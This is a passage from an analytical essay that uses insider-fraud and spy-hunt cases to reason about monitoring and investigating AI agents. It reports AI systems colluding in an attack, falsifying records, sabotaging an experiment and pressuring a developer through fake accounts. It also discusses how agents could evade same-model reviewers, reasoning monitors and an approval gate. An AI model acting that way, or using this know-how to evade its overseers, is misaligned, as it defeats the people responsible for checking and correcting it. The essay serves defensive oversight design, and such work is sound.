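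Leeson did not control every record. Account 88888 appeared in a file London received on margin, the deposits an exchange requires against possible losses. Hansard records that London sent him the money for these deposits without checking his requests against any trades. Barings believed it was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

### What a second person adds

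Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve or record it. If Barings had put someone independent in charge of the back office, Leeson would have needed to recruit that person, deceive them or forge the documents they relied on. Recruiting an accomplice is risky because the person approached may report the attempt.

The division also helps an investigator afterwards, because it leaves two records to compare. Suppose a trader reports selling at one price and a clerk has separately recorded another price from the exchange. The first mismatch gives the investigator a date, an amount and two people to ask. If both records agree but the exchange's own data contradicts them, she has to look for collusion, for a clerk who copied the trader's figures, or for someone who could edit both records. As with Madoff, the comparison is useful only if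 the suspect did not supply both records.

Investigators also need to check that duties were actually separated. At the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, Toshihide Iguchi both traded bonds and ran the department that held them. When American examiners objected in 1993, a senior official falsely stated in writing that the bank had separated the two jobs. Two years later, Iguchi confessed to hiding $1.1 billion in losses over about twelve years. Even real separation can fail if a trader deceives the back office, as one did at the French bank Société Générale.

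Mandatory leave is a related check, in which a second person temporarily takes over the whole job. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) asks American banks to keep people in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. The absent employee cannot work remotely, someone else processes the daily work, and the absence lasts long enough for pending transactions to clear. Someone else has to do the work because a fraudster could otherwise catch up on the forgeries after returning.

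Barings had an accidental trial of this in January 1995, while Leeson was in London. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*, reported that the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million shortfall in account 88888. Nobody else in Leeson's office could explain the account, and the exchange complained to Jones about this in writing. Barings collapsed seven weeks later. A longer absence might not have saved the bank, but a replacement would have had to open the account to answer the exchange's question. When Leeson fled in late February, his colleagues found the cause of the losses within a day.

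The statistical evidence for mandatory leave is encouraging but fairly weak. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), finds that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of the study, reports that the median loss was 49% lower at organisations that used job rotation and mandatory leave. But organisations that enforce leave probably have better controls overall, so leave may explain only part of the difference.

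### Copies share blind spots

The case for a second reviewer is partly arithmetic. Suppose agents commit 10,000 bad acts and each of two reviewers misses 5% of them, or 500. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 5% of the 500 that got past the first, so 25 acts, or 0.25% of the total, get past both.

Suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of harm that neither has learned to recognise. Both then miss the same 250 acts. Each also misses 250 of the remaining 9,750 for unrelated reasons, and by chance both miss about six of the same acts. Together they miss about 256 acts, or 2.6%, which is ten times as many as before. A third reviewer with the same weakness would hardly help, because all three would still miss the 250 acts.

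Two copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They won't always make the same mistake, because they may be given different information and their output is usually somewhat random. Telling one copy to look for reasons to reject an action may also help. But if the model never learned to recognise some kind of harm, a new instruction may not help either copy detect it.

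The calculation also treats the bad acts as a random selection. An agent that wants to get something past a copy of itself is well placed to predict what the copy would overlook or excuse. If it chose such acts, the reviewers might miss far more than 2.6%.

Shared aims are a bigger problem than shared errors, because a reviewer with the same aim as the model may notice the harm and approve it anyway. Leeson would have had to persuade an independent clerk to risk prison for him, but a copy of the model with the same unintended aim may need no persuasion. None of the roughly 1,200 agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face incident told a human.

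If an agent and a copy of it that reviewed the work both record that a change was harmless, an investigator should give the two records little more weight than one. Copies can still catch occasional slips, much as people catch their own typing errors on a second reading.

Putting an AI agent on leave has the same weakness. A company can suspend a long-running agent, withdraw its login credentials and give its work to another system until all pending jobs finish, which may take hours instead of weeks. If the replacement is a copy that inherits the first agent's notes, it may continue the concealment. An agent that normally runs for only an hour has no ongoing activity to interrupt, so the investigator would instead look for files or scheduled tasks that carry a deception from one run to the next.

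### Other models, people and fixed rules

A model from another developer has different weights and probably some different blind spots. But developers train on much of the same public text, so a company shouldn't assume that the two models' misses are independent. It can measure the overlap by giving both models the same known bad acts and counting how many both miss. In the example above, about 25 joint misses would suggest independence, and about 256 would suggest a large shared cause. This test won't detect whether the models would cooperate in real use, which matters because copies of two different OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack.

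Having a second model review actions also costs money. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had three models judge proposed actions and paid an average of $0.22 per decision. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. At the average price, reviewing 100,000 actions would cost $22,000.

Human reviewers don't share the agent's weights and can ask what an action is for, but they are slow. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request can check 480 in an eight-hour day, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. Reviewers can also give in to pressure like the pressure Claude Mythos 5 put on a developer through fake accounts. It makes sense to save human approval for rare actions that would be hard to undo.

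Fixed rules take few resources to apply, and a program that applies them has no aims to share with the agent. The program gives the same answer every time, but it blocks only what its author thought to describe. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a payroll database but can't easily detect that the agent's report about the database is false.

### A measured test of separation

Jing, an independent researcher, built a system in which fixed rules are the second party. A planner drafts an action, and a gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. The agent cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

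Each approval works once, and only for the exact file the gate examined. Jing added these limits after tests showed that an agent could reuse an old approval or change a file after the gate approved it. Leeson similarly had clerks alter prices after the trades.

The main test used 117 harmful commands in disguised forms, along with 54 ordinary tasks to measure how much legitimate work the controls would block.

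| Controls | Harmful commands let through | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles helped, but nearly a third of the harmful commands still got through until Jing added a sandbox, whose limits apply even to approved actions. The sandbox also blocked the ordinary tasks because its boundaries did not match the gate's rules.

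The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing actually ran some of the commands, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. But the simulation had predicted none of those five, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that the simulation was accurate.

Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they let through 90% to 100% of a smaller set of disguised commands. These figures include cases where the model asked for confirmation, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. They would be lower if a careful human answered instead.

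Jing's log also had a fault that an investigator could have mistaken for tampering. When two processes wrote to the log at once, it lost almost 10% of the entries, and with eight, 31%. A repair stopped the losses in later tests but made each entry about four and a half times slower to write.

Jing assumes that the adversary is either the agent itself or an outsider who has planted instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). The gate checks only the proposed action, so it works the same way in both cases. But Jing wrote the harmful actions in advance, and no model chose them in pursuit of its own aims, so the results are better evidence about blocking known attacks than about containing a model that looks for new ones.

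Planted instructions usually affect the agents that read them, and a developer can remove the source. An aim that came from training could be present in every copy, and those copies could keep trying different actions for weeks. They could also do harm without breaking any of the 17 rules, for instance by quietly spoiling an experiment they have permission to edit. Jing did not test collusion between agents, or what happens when the gate refers a decision to a human and the agent argues for approval.

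## Would unusual behaviour have given the insider away?

Unusual behaviour would often have given the insider away if somebody had checked the explanation for it. But the same behaviour is common among people who have done nothing wrong, so it is a poor basis for an accusation. Behavioural anomaly review means looking for departures from a person's or system's normal behaviour that might indicate wrongdoing. It can catch insiders who get past the separation of duties. Staff at the French bank Société Générale had dozens of chances to catch one before the bank lost €4.9 billion.

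### The alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a trading desk that was supposed to offset nearly all its risks. From 2005 he made unauthorised bets on whether share prices would rise or fall, and in 2007 the bets became enormous. He hid the bets by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset them, then cancelled those trades before anyone was due to confirm them. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, counts 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

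The inspectors defined an alert as an email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and 10 with no established link. Control staff mostly followed their procedures. They asked Kerviel about the anomaly, he explained it or cancelled the trade, and the discrepancy disappeared. The table lists some of these alerts, along with warnings that reached his managers in other ways.

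| What someone noticed | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Trades with no named counterparty or broker | January to October 2007 | Support staff did not check whether Kerviel's explanations were true |
| Earnings discrepancies of up to €1.1 billion with a subsidiary | First half of 2007 | Accountants accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Breaches of risk limits and other risk warnings | July 2006 to October 2007 | Risk staff blamed recurring computer problems and made sure the figures returned to normal |
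| Two cash loans of €500 million | July 2007 | Kerviel told a manager that he no longer needed them |
| Questions from Eurex, a futures exchange, about his trading | November 2007 | The compliance department passed on his explanations, and his manager did not react |
| Reluctance to take holiday | 2006 and 2007 | A manager raised it four times and accepted his references to his father's death |

Kerviel varied his fictitious trades, so he seldom had to deal with the same control staff twice. He also forged seven emails to support his explanations. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's controls, found that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that its explanation was correct. The bank also had no systematic way of collecting red flags and passing them to senior managers.

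The alert that exposed Kerviel was also nearly dismissed. On 7 January 2008 a daily risk report showed a huge exposure to a single counterparty. A colleague asked him about it and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

But the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed were working from data copied on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. They kept asking questions, so he named a different counterparty and produced another forged email. On Saturday 19 January the bank contacted that counterparty and discovered that the trade was fictitious. By then his real bets came to €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion unwinding them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden 2007 profit of €1.5 billion.

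The people who closed the earlier alerts are easy to judge too harshly, because the inspectors collected those alerts after they knew whom to look for and do not report how many similar alerts other traders caused. The trader's declared earnings had grown sixfold in a year, but in one main category, trading on the bank's own account, he ranked only 15th of 143 traders in his division. A search for unusually successful traders would have turned up 14 others first. Comparing his earnings with his assignment would have been more useful. Of the €25 million he reported in that category, the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to legitimate trades.

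The fictitious trades were themselves unusual, but the bank had no control that looked for cancelled trades. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists such a control among the bank's priorities after the fraud.

The inspectors then searched the rest of the trading business for Kerviel's methods and for warning signs such as taking little holiday and making fast-growing profits. They examined 315 people and concluded that none had used his methods. Many innocent employees can therefore resemble a fraudster closely enough to need checking.

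These findings come from the bank, which had an interest in the outcome. Its inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the fraud, but he has always maintained that they did. In February, Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) found no evidence of an accomplice. In May the inspectors reported signs that an assistant might have helped him, but they had been unable to question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

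### From grievance to sabotage

The best-known research on the warning signs of computer sabotage comes from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examines 49 cases of sabotage by insiders between 1996 and 2002. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) uses the 30 of these cases that had enough information to reconstruct how each developed.

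| Stage | Examples | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointed expectation | A small bonus, no promotion, less authority | 100% |
| Stressful event | A poor appraisal, a suspension, a divorce | 97% |
| Worrying behaviour that others noticed | Conflicts with colleagues, absence, poor work | 97% |
| Technical preparation that the organisation missed | Hacking tools, secret accounts, missing backups | 87% |
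| A way into the system that managers didn't know about | A secret account, a remote connection | 75% |

In the full set of 49 cases, 59% of the saboteurs were former employees by the time they attacked, and 92% attacked after a setback at work such as a dismissal or a demotion.

These percentages are much less useful for finding a saboteur than they look, because an employer needs to know how many people with a stressful event become saboteurs, and the percentages show only how many saboteurs had a stressful event. Most people who get a poor appraisal or a divorce never damage anything. Moore and colleagues did not study a comparison group of ordinary employees, and they warn that their findings cannot be generalised to other cases with any confidence.

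The sample also contains only insiders who were identified. A patient saboteur who stays polite, keeps regular hours and makes the damage look like a software bug would probably not be in it. Colleagues interviewed after an arrest will also describe behaviour that they would not otherwise have mentioned. Moore and colleagues found that all 30 saboteurs had "personal predispositions", but their examples range from arrests and bullying to seizure disorders and poor hygiene. An employer who treated all of these as warning signs would harass many people and probably learn little.

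The technical signs are better evidence because fewer innocent people produce them. Many employees resent a manager, but few of them create a secret account that would still work after they were fired.

### Davis Lu

Davis Lu's case fits the CERT sequence closely. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes how Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company, began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in. He also wrote a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The switch activated on 9 September and affected thousands of users around the world.

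Federal accounts of that day differ slightly. The Justice Department says the company had placed Lu on leave, while *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, says the company had dismissed him. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The reorganisation helps explain why Lu did it, but it would have been a poor way to identify him, since reorganisations usually disappoint many people. He had also searched the internet for how to gain higher system privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. These searches were more specific, but a developer may have good reasons to make any of them. The strongest evidence was the kill switch, which he had named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory",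 the company's directory of user accounts.

### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the thing sought is present. When it is very low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 90 bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. A person who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 42 working weeks to review them all.

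The flags are still informative. A session picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, and a flag raises this about 90-fold. That justifies looking more closely at the session, but not concluding that the agent did anything wrong.

Catching more of the bad sessions hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. If the company cut the share of good sessions it flags from 1% to 0.01%, it would have about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. Running every flagged session through a second detector with the original error rates would have a similar effect, leaving 81 bad sessions and about 100 good ones flagged. But a second detector helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, so it is usually better to check an outside record than to have a second model read the same transcript.

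The same arithmetic applies when employers screen employees with polygraphs and when hospitals look for murderers among nurses who were on duty for an unusual number of deaths.

### Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a nurse in The Hague. After a baby died unexpectedly in September 2001, the children's hospital where she worked reviewed earlier deaths and emergencies, found that she had been present at many of them, and went to the police. A court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003. The following year an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

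At the first trial, an expert testified that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. He had calculated a probability for each of three wards she had worked on and, in effect, multiplied them together. This method makes anyone who has worked on several wards look guilty. If half of all nurses would match or exceed a nurse's record on each ward, her probability for each ward would be one in two. After 20 wards, multiplying these probabilities would give about one in a million.

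The data were also unreliable. Doctors had first considered most of the deaths natural, and hospital staff reclassified some of them after they began to suspect de Berk. Six children died on her ward at the children's hospital during the three years she worked there, compared with seven in the three years before. The calculation also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to face an incident on any shift, although some shifts and patients are much riskier than others. Statisticians who allowed for these differences got figures closer to one in 25.

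Even a correct calculation would not have given the probability that she was innocent. Nurses who murder patients are extremely rare, and a country with many thousands of nurses will have some with very unlucky records. The court needed to compare two unlikely explanations, murder and bad luck, and the expert's figure covered only bad luck.

The appeal court said it did not rely on the statistics. It accepted medical evidence that she had poisoned some patients, and then required less evidence for the other deaths. It also relied on her diary, where she had written about a "compulsion", which she said meant reading tarot cards. The evidence of poisoning was later discredited, and in 2010 a court acquitted her. She had spent more than six years in prison and had a stroke there.

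Nobody at Société Générale combined the alerts, while investigators in The Hague combined suspicious coincidences far too readily. Investigators can reasonably add up warning signs to decide what to check first, but they then need evidence that could clear the suspect. One call to Kerviel's supposed counterparty would have supported him if the trade had been real. The deaths on de Berk's shifts could not provide such evidence, because investigators first had to establish that any of them were murders.

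### What differs for an AI agent

An AI agent has no private life in which an investigator could notice a divorce or a purchase it shouldn't be able to afford, like the house the CIA officer Aldrich Ames bought while spying for Moscow. Most of the early part of the CERT sequence is therefore missing. The closest equivalent to a grievance may be a conflict between the agent and its instructions, like the objections Gemini 3.1 Pro raised before it sabotaged a simulated experiment. The technical signs apply much better to AI agents. An investigator can look for an agent that creates an account nobody asked for, searches for login credentials or deletes logs.

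Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an AI agent. A bank can compare a trader with his colleagues, but the agents working alongside an AI agent may be copies of the same model. During the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the agents active on the main message board joined in, so a detector that looked for outliers would have flagged any agent that refused.

Developers can compare an agent with earlier versions of the model, with other companies' models, or with the same model on tasks where it has nothing to gain from cheating. None of these comparisons is perfect. For example, a new version may behave differently for harmless reasons. It is often better to ask whether an action was authorised than whether it was unusual, because authorisation doesn't depend on how many agents take the same action.

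AI developers can keep more complete records than the bank's inspectors had. The inspectors searched emails and phone recordings only for the key people and periods, and no recording could show them what Kerviel was thinking. An AI developer can store and search every action of every agent, along with the reasoning the model wrote. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions. Reading the reasoning helps less if training has taught the model to hide its intentions.

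Developers can also measure a detector's error rates by planting sessions of staged misbehaviour among ordinary ones, whereas a bank can't ask its traders to commit fraud as a test. The measured rates may be too low, though, because staged misbehaviour is probably easier to spot than real misbehaviour, and models sometimes recognise a test.

### What monitoring has found so far

Large searches of agent transcripts are now practical, but their results are hard to interpret. When Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, it found no other incident as severe as the ones it had disclosed. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have produced about 4.8 million false alarms, so such a search has to be much stricter about what it flags, and stricter searches generally miss more real incidents. Anthropic's result is therefore fairly reassuring about obvious break-ins but much less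 reassuring about quiet sabotage.

The Hugging Face agents wrote openly for days about going beyond what they were allowed to do, so the evidence was available before the attack. Even afterwards, the first search by Wijk and colleagues missed the falsified entries. A complete and readable record is useful only if someone searches it for the right thing, preferably in time to stop the attack.

False alarms about agents do less direct harm than false alarms about nurses. A company can pause an agent for an hour without ruining anyone's life, so it can act on weaker evidence. But a reviewer with thousands of alerts to clear will be tempted to accept whatever explanation the agent gives, especially if the agent also offers to undo the problem. Société Générale's staff did much the same with far fewer alerts. One remedy is to require anyone who closes an alert to record what they checked besides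 the agent's explanation.

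## What have hunts for spies cost, in traitors missed and innocents accused?

Missed traitors have led to deaths, and false accusations have ended loyal officers' careers. In the 1980s, while Aldrich Ames was selling the identities of the CIA's Soviet sources, American spy hunters accepted innocent explanations too easily, much as Société Générale's staff did. Twenty years earlier the CIA had made the opposite mistake and hunted for a traitor it never found. That hunt gave spy hunting a bad name inside the agency, which contributed to the later failure.

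### Angleton's search for a mole

James Angleton ran CIA counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, from 1954 to 1974. In the early 1960s Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, defected to the United States. According to an internal CIA account, he brought several dozen leads pointing to American citizens, some supposedly inside the agency. The resulting investigations of CIA staff peaked in 1964 and 1965.

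One of the weak leads was that the mole, a spy working inside the CIA, had a name beginning with K. Peter Karlow, a decorated veteran of the Second World War, came under suspicion, and Angleton forced him out in 1963. According to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016), Karlow was entirely innocent. The CIA apologised more than 25 years later and reportedly paid him close to $500,000.

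Estimates of the damage depend on what one counts. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* lists 14 officers whom Angleton and his colleagues investigated closely without finding any espionage. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, an article on David Wise's book *Molehunt*, reports more than 120 damaged or ruined careers. The search also nearly halted the CIA's own operations against the Soviet Union, according to a 1992 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, and Angleton himself eventually came under suspicion.

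Angleton's search started mostly from a claim that a spy existed, rather than from a particular operation that had gone wrong. This made it very hard for anyone to clear himself. An officer accused of betraying a specific source can show that he never knew about that source, but an officer suspected because his name begins with K has no specific act to disprove.

The case of Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, was worse. He defected in 1964 and contradicted some of what Golitsyn had said. Golitsyn had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, so CIA officers who believed him took the contradictions as evidence that Nosenko was a fake. They held Nosenko in isolation without charge for more than three years, and he never confessed. The CIA later accepted him as genuine and hired him as a consultant, though some former officers continued to doubt him.

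It was reasonable to suspect a deception, since the KGB did run them. The mistake was to adopt a theory that fitted anything Nosenko might do, so that no answer could count in his favour. If he had agreed with Golitsyn, he could have been trying to gain trust, and if he had confessed, that would have confirmed the suspicion.

### Can good behaviour be evidence of guilt?

Good behaviour can be evidence of guilt only if guilty people behave well more often than innocent people do. Usually they behave well less often, so a clean record is at least slight evidence of innocence.

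Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspects are guilty, and an inspection flags 60 of the guilty and 45 of the 900 innocent. A flagged suspect has a 57% chance of being guilty (60 out of 105). A suspect with a clean result has a 4.5% chance (40 out of 895), down from 10% before the inspection. The probability of guilt must still average 10% over all 1,000 suspects, so if a flag raises it, a clean result must lower it.

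If the guilty are very skilled and the inspection catches only 10 of them, the chance of guilt after a clean result is 9.5% (90 out of 945), almost what it was before. An investigator who fears a skilled opponent can therefore reasonably treat a clean result as very weak evidence of innocence, but not as evidence of guilt.

Madoff's steady profits were suspicious because honest traders hardly ever achieve them. Erratic profits would therefore have counted in his favour. An investigator who would find either result incriminating learns nothing from the one she gets.

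### How the CIA missed Ames

Ames worked in the office that checked the security of the CIA's Soviet operations. In April 1985 he offered the KGB information for $50,000, and in June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes what followed as a virtual collapse of the CIA's Soviet operations. Ten sources died, and Ames remained free until February 1994.

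The CIA soon knew that something was badly wrong. But a senior official who reviewed the lost cases concluded that each could be explained by its own problems, such as careless handling. Such explanations may have been plausible for any single case, but were much less so for more than 20 operations lost in quick succession. Reviewing the cases one at a time made that easy to miss.

Another former CIA officer, Edward Lee Howard, had also been talking to the KGB, which explained some of the losses. By mid-1988 investigators counted 16 lost sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven others. He could not have betrayed the remaining six, so those losses must have had another cause.

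A four-person task force had been working on the problem since October 1986. It looked for what the lost cases had in common, but it drew up no formal list of suspects and investigated no likely individual. It then spent months investigating whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. When that lead failed in 1987, the search for a mole mostly stopped until 1991.

The search was weak partly because officers were reluctant to suspect their colleagues. In 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, complained of his operations staff's "unwillingness to accept even as a possibility" that one of them might be spying for the Soviet Union. The CIA Inspector General also traced the weakness to Angleton, whose excesses had caused counterintelligence to lose legitimacy that it never regained. Officers could dismiss an unwelcome question by comparing the person who asked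 it to Angleton.

The KGB encouraged these mistakes. It spread word that Howard was to blame and fed the CIA stories about careless handling. CIA officers recognised some of these stories as false, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that this led them to ask what the KGB was trying to protect. When investigators discover that someone has planted a false explanation, that is itself a clue.

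The clearest warning about Ames was his spending. In November 1989 a colleague who knew him well reported that he was living beyond his means. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He told people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, but the colleague knew it wasn't. One investigator took up the case and by January 1990 had records of three large cash transactions. He then went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.

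The same investigator had already examined another officer who was spending more than his salary. The officer showed that the money came from his spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed him from sensitive work. Inheritance could therefore explain such spending, but somebody needed to check. Ames had prepared a notarised letter describing the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, and later said that nobody asked him about it.

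### Comparing what was lost with who had access

A fairly simple method finally worked. In 1991 two CIA officers and two agents from the FBI, which investigates espionage inside the United States, formed a joint unit. They listed the lost cases and identified 198 CIA employees who had known about them. They chose 29 for closer attention and then looked for evidence from outside the CIA.

The unit's members admitted that they narrowed the list from 198 people to 29 more by judgment than by any systematic method. The FBI agents mostly went by who had access. The CIA officers knew many of the people on the list, and some of them relied on "vibes". Everyone listed Ames as a suspect, but some members of the unit considered other people more suspicious.

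Outside records were decisive in the Ames case. In 1992 banks and credit card companies reported that hundreds of thousands of dollars had passed through Ames's accounts and that he and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month. The unit found that many of the deposits matched the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, which the CIA had approved because it thought Ames was trying to recruit the man. Ames had also failed to report some meetings. FBI headquarters had no record of these, but the FBI's Washington field office had records of many.

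Ames's deposits followed lunches with a Soviet diplomat, which was much better evidence against him than his drinking or poor work. An inheritance could explain the money, but it was very unlikely to arrive in instalments after those lunches. However, the unit had checked finances and built a detailed chronology only for Ames, so it could not tell whether anyone else's records showed a similar pattern. The FBI was not certain until September 1993, when it searched his rubbish and found a note about a secret meeting.

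The comparison can also mislead investigators if there was more than one traitor. In 1985 Ames betrayed two KGB officers who were working for the FBI, and four months later Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, betrayed the same two men. Finding Ames explained how the KGB had learned about them, but it did not clear anyone else who had known.

### Hanssen and the wrong man

Hanssen spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) publicly summarizes the Department of Justice Inspector General's investigation into why the FBI took so long to catch him.

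The FBI learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested the two KGB officers, and it set up a task force of six. Document controls were so poor that its members couldn't work out which FBI employees had known about the two men, so they investigated nobody. In September 1987 they reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, which was true only because they had no way of finding any.

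After Ames's arrest, the FBI searched for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early on that he worked for the CIA, and it settled on a CIA officer, Brian Kelley. The Inspector General considered the initial focus on the CIA understandable given the evidence at the time. But the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might work for the FBI.

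Investigators found no conclusive evidence against Kelley, yet became convinced that he was guilty. They trusted the identification partly because they believed an objective and scientific process had produced it. But that process could not have identified Hanssen if the list of suspects contained only CIA employees, however carefully investigators ranked them.

They also tested Kelley by sending a man to his house who posed as a Russian contact, warned him that he was about to be caught, and offered to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit to the CIA the next day. According to accounts published after the FBI cleared him, investigators concluded that he was an exceptionally disciplined spy. An innocent officer would very probably report such a visit and a guilty one might well not, so his report should have made them doubt that he was a spy.

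Several senior FBI managers had doubts, but the FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley's guilt as certain and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The managers expected the prosecutors to refuse for lack of evidence, but the prosecutors were relying on the FBI, which had not told them about important weaknesses in the case.

Meanwhile Hanssen made thousands of unjustified searches in the FBI's computer system, including for his own name, his address, and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system logged them, but the FBI reviewed such logs only after an allegation, so it could not see the best evidence for opening an inquiry until it had already opened one. In 1999 Hanssen came across the hunt for the mole and learned the CIA suspect's name within a day.

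In 2000 the FBI bought a KGB file from a former Russian intelligence officer. It included a recorded telephone call but not the spy's name. The investigators expected to hear Kelley on the recording and recognised Hanssen instead.

### When every copy of a model is a suspect

Comparing losses with access helps much less when the suspects are all sessions of one AI model. Thousands of sessions may have had access to whatever was damaged, and an aim acquired in training could be present in all of them, so clearing one does little to clear the rest. The investigator should therefore list model versions as well as individual sessions, along with every employee or outsider who had access.

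The investigator should also look at what was not damaged, which the CIA's first task force never did thoroughly. If a company finds that someone has quietly altered the data in 12 of its 60 experiments, for example, she should also look at the other 48.

| Suspect | Access to the 12 damaged experiments | Access to the 48 undamaged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Current model version | 12 | 47 |
| Previous model version | 5 | 20 |
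| A contractor's account | 12 | 6 |

The previous version could not have damaged all 12 experiments alone, because it had no access to seven of them. The current version could reach all 12, but it could also reach nearly everything else, so its access is hardly evidence against it. The contractor's account is more suspicious, because two-thirds of the experiments it could reach were damaged, compared with a fifth of all the experiments. That still doesn't prove the contractor did it, because an agent may have used his login. The investigator would next ask the company that stores the data for its own record of who changed the files, and from where.

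Withdrawing a model while this goes on deprives customers of a service they rely on, and the replacement may be no safer. The developer can limit these problems by withdrawing only the model's access to the affected systems.

The CIA left Ames in sensitive posts and delayed his polygraph partly to avoid alerting him. Developers have an advantage here, because a new session of a model has no information about an investigation unless it can get it from a source such as shared notes or further training data. Hanssen searched FBI files for signs that he was under investigation, which is a good reason to keep investigators' files off any system that AI agents can search.

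Angleton's mistake is especially easy to make with AI. A capable model with aims of its own might well behave perfectly in every test, so people who worry about this are right to discount good results. But they should say in advance what would reassure them. For example, suppose Claude Mythos 5.2 breaks out of test environments less often than earlier models only because it recognizes the tests. It should then break out more often when researchers suppress its internal signals of test awareness. If it doesn't, the suspicion should weaken. Anyone who then replies that the model must have recognized that test too should have to name a result that would change their mind.

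### When to open an inquiry and when to close it

An unexplained loss should be enough to open an inquiry, even if nobody has accused anyone. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended a permanent FBI unit that would work out how each betrayed source or operation had been lost. An AI developer could similarly routinely examine every unexplained deletion, leak or altered log. Asking whether a model was responsible would then be less of an accusation.

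Investigators should examine a particular model more intensively only if it had access to at least some of what was damaged and there is also evidence that innocent agents rarely produce, such as a falsified record or a search for the investigators' files. The ability to deceive is not enough, because most advanced models have it and treating it as grounds for investigation would put them all under permanent suspicion.

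Investigators should clear a model if they can show that it could not have caused the damage, or if an outside record supports another explanation that accounts for the damage. They should not clear it just because several weak checks found nothing wrong. The CIA set aside the inquiry into Ames in the autumn of 1991 after a background check, a polygraph he had passed, and a report from Bogotá, based on very limited information, that his wife's family was financially stable. None of these checks had established where his money came from.

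Often the evidence will not show whether the model is guilty. The investigators should then set a date on which they will drop the suspicion unless a test they have named in advance supports it, and the developer should restore the model's access in stages while monitoring it more closely. But the investigators should keep investigating the loss itself. The FBI's task force could have reported in 1987 that it did not know who had betrayed the two KGB officers, and that its records were too poor to rule anyone out.

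## How is intent proved without an admission?

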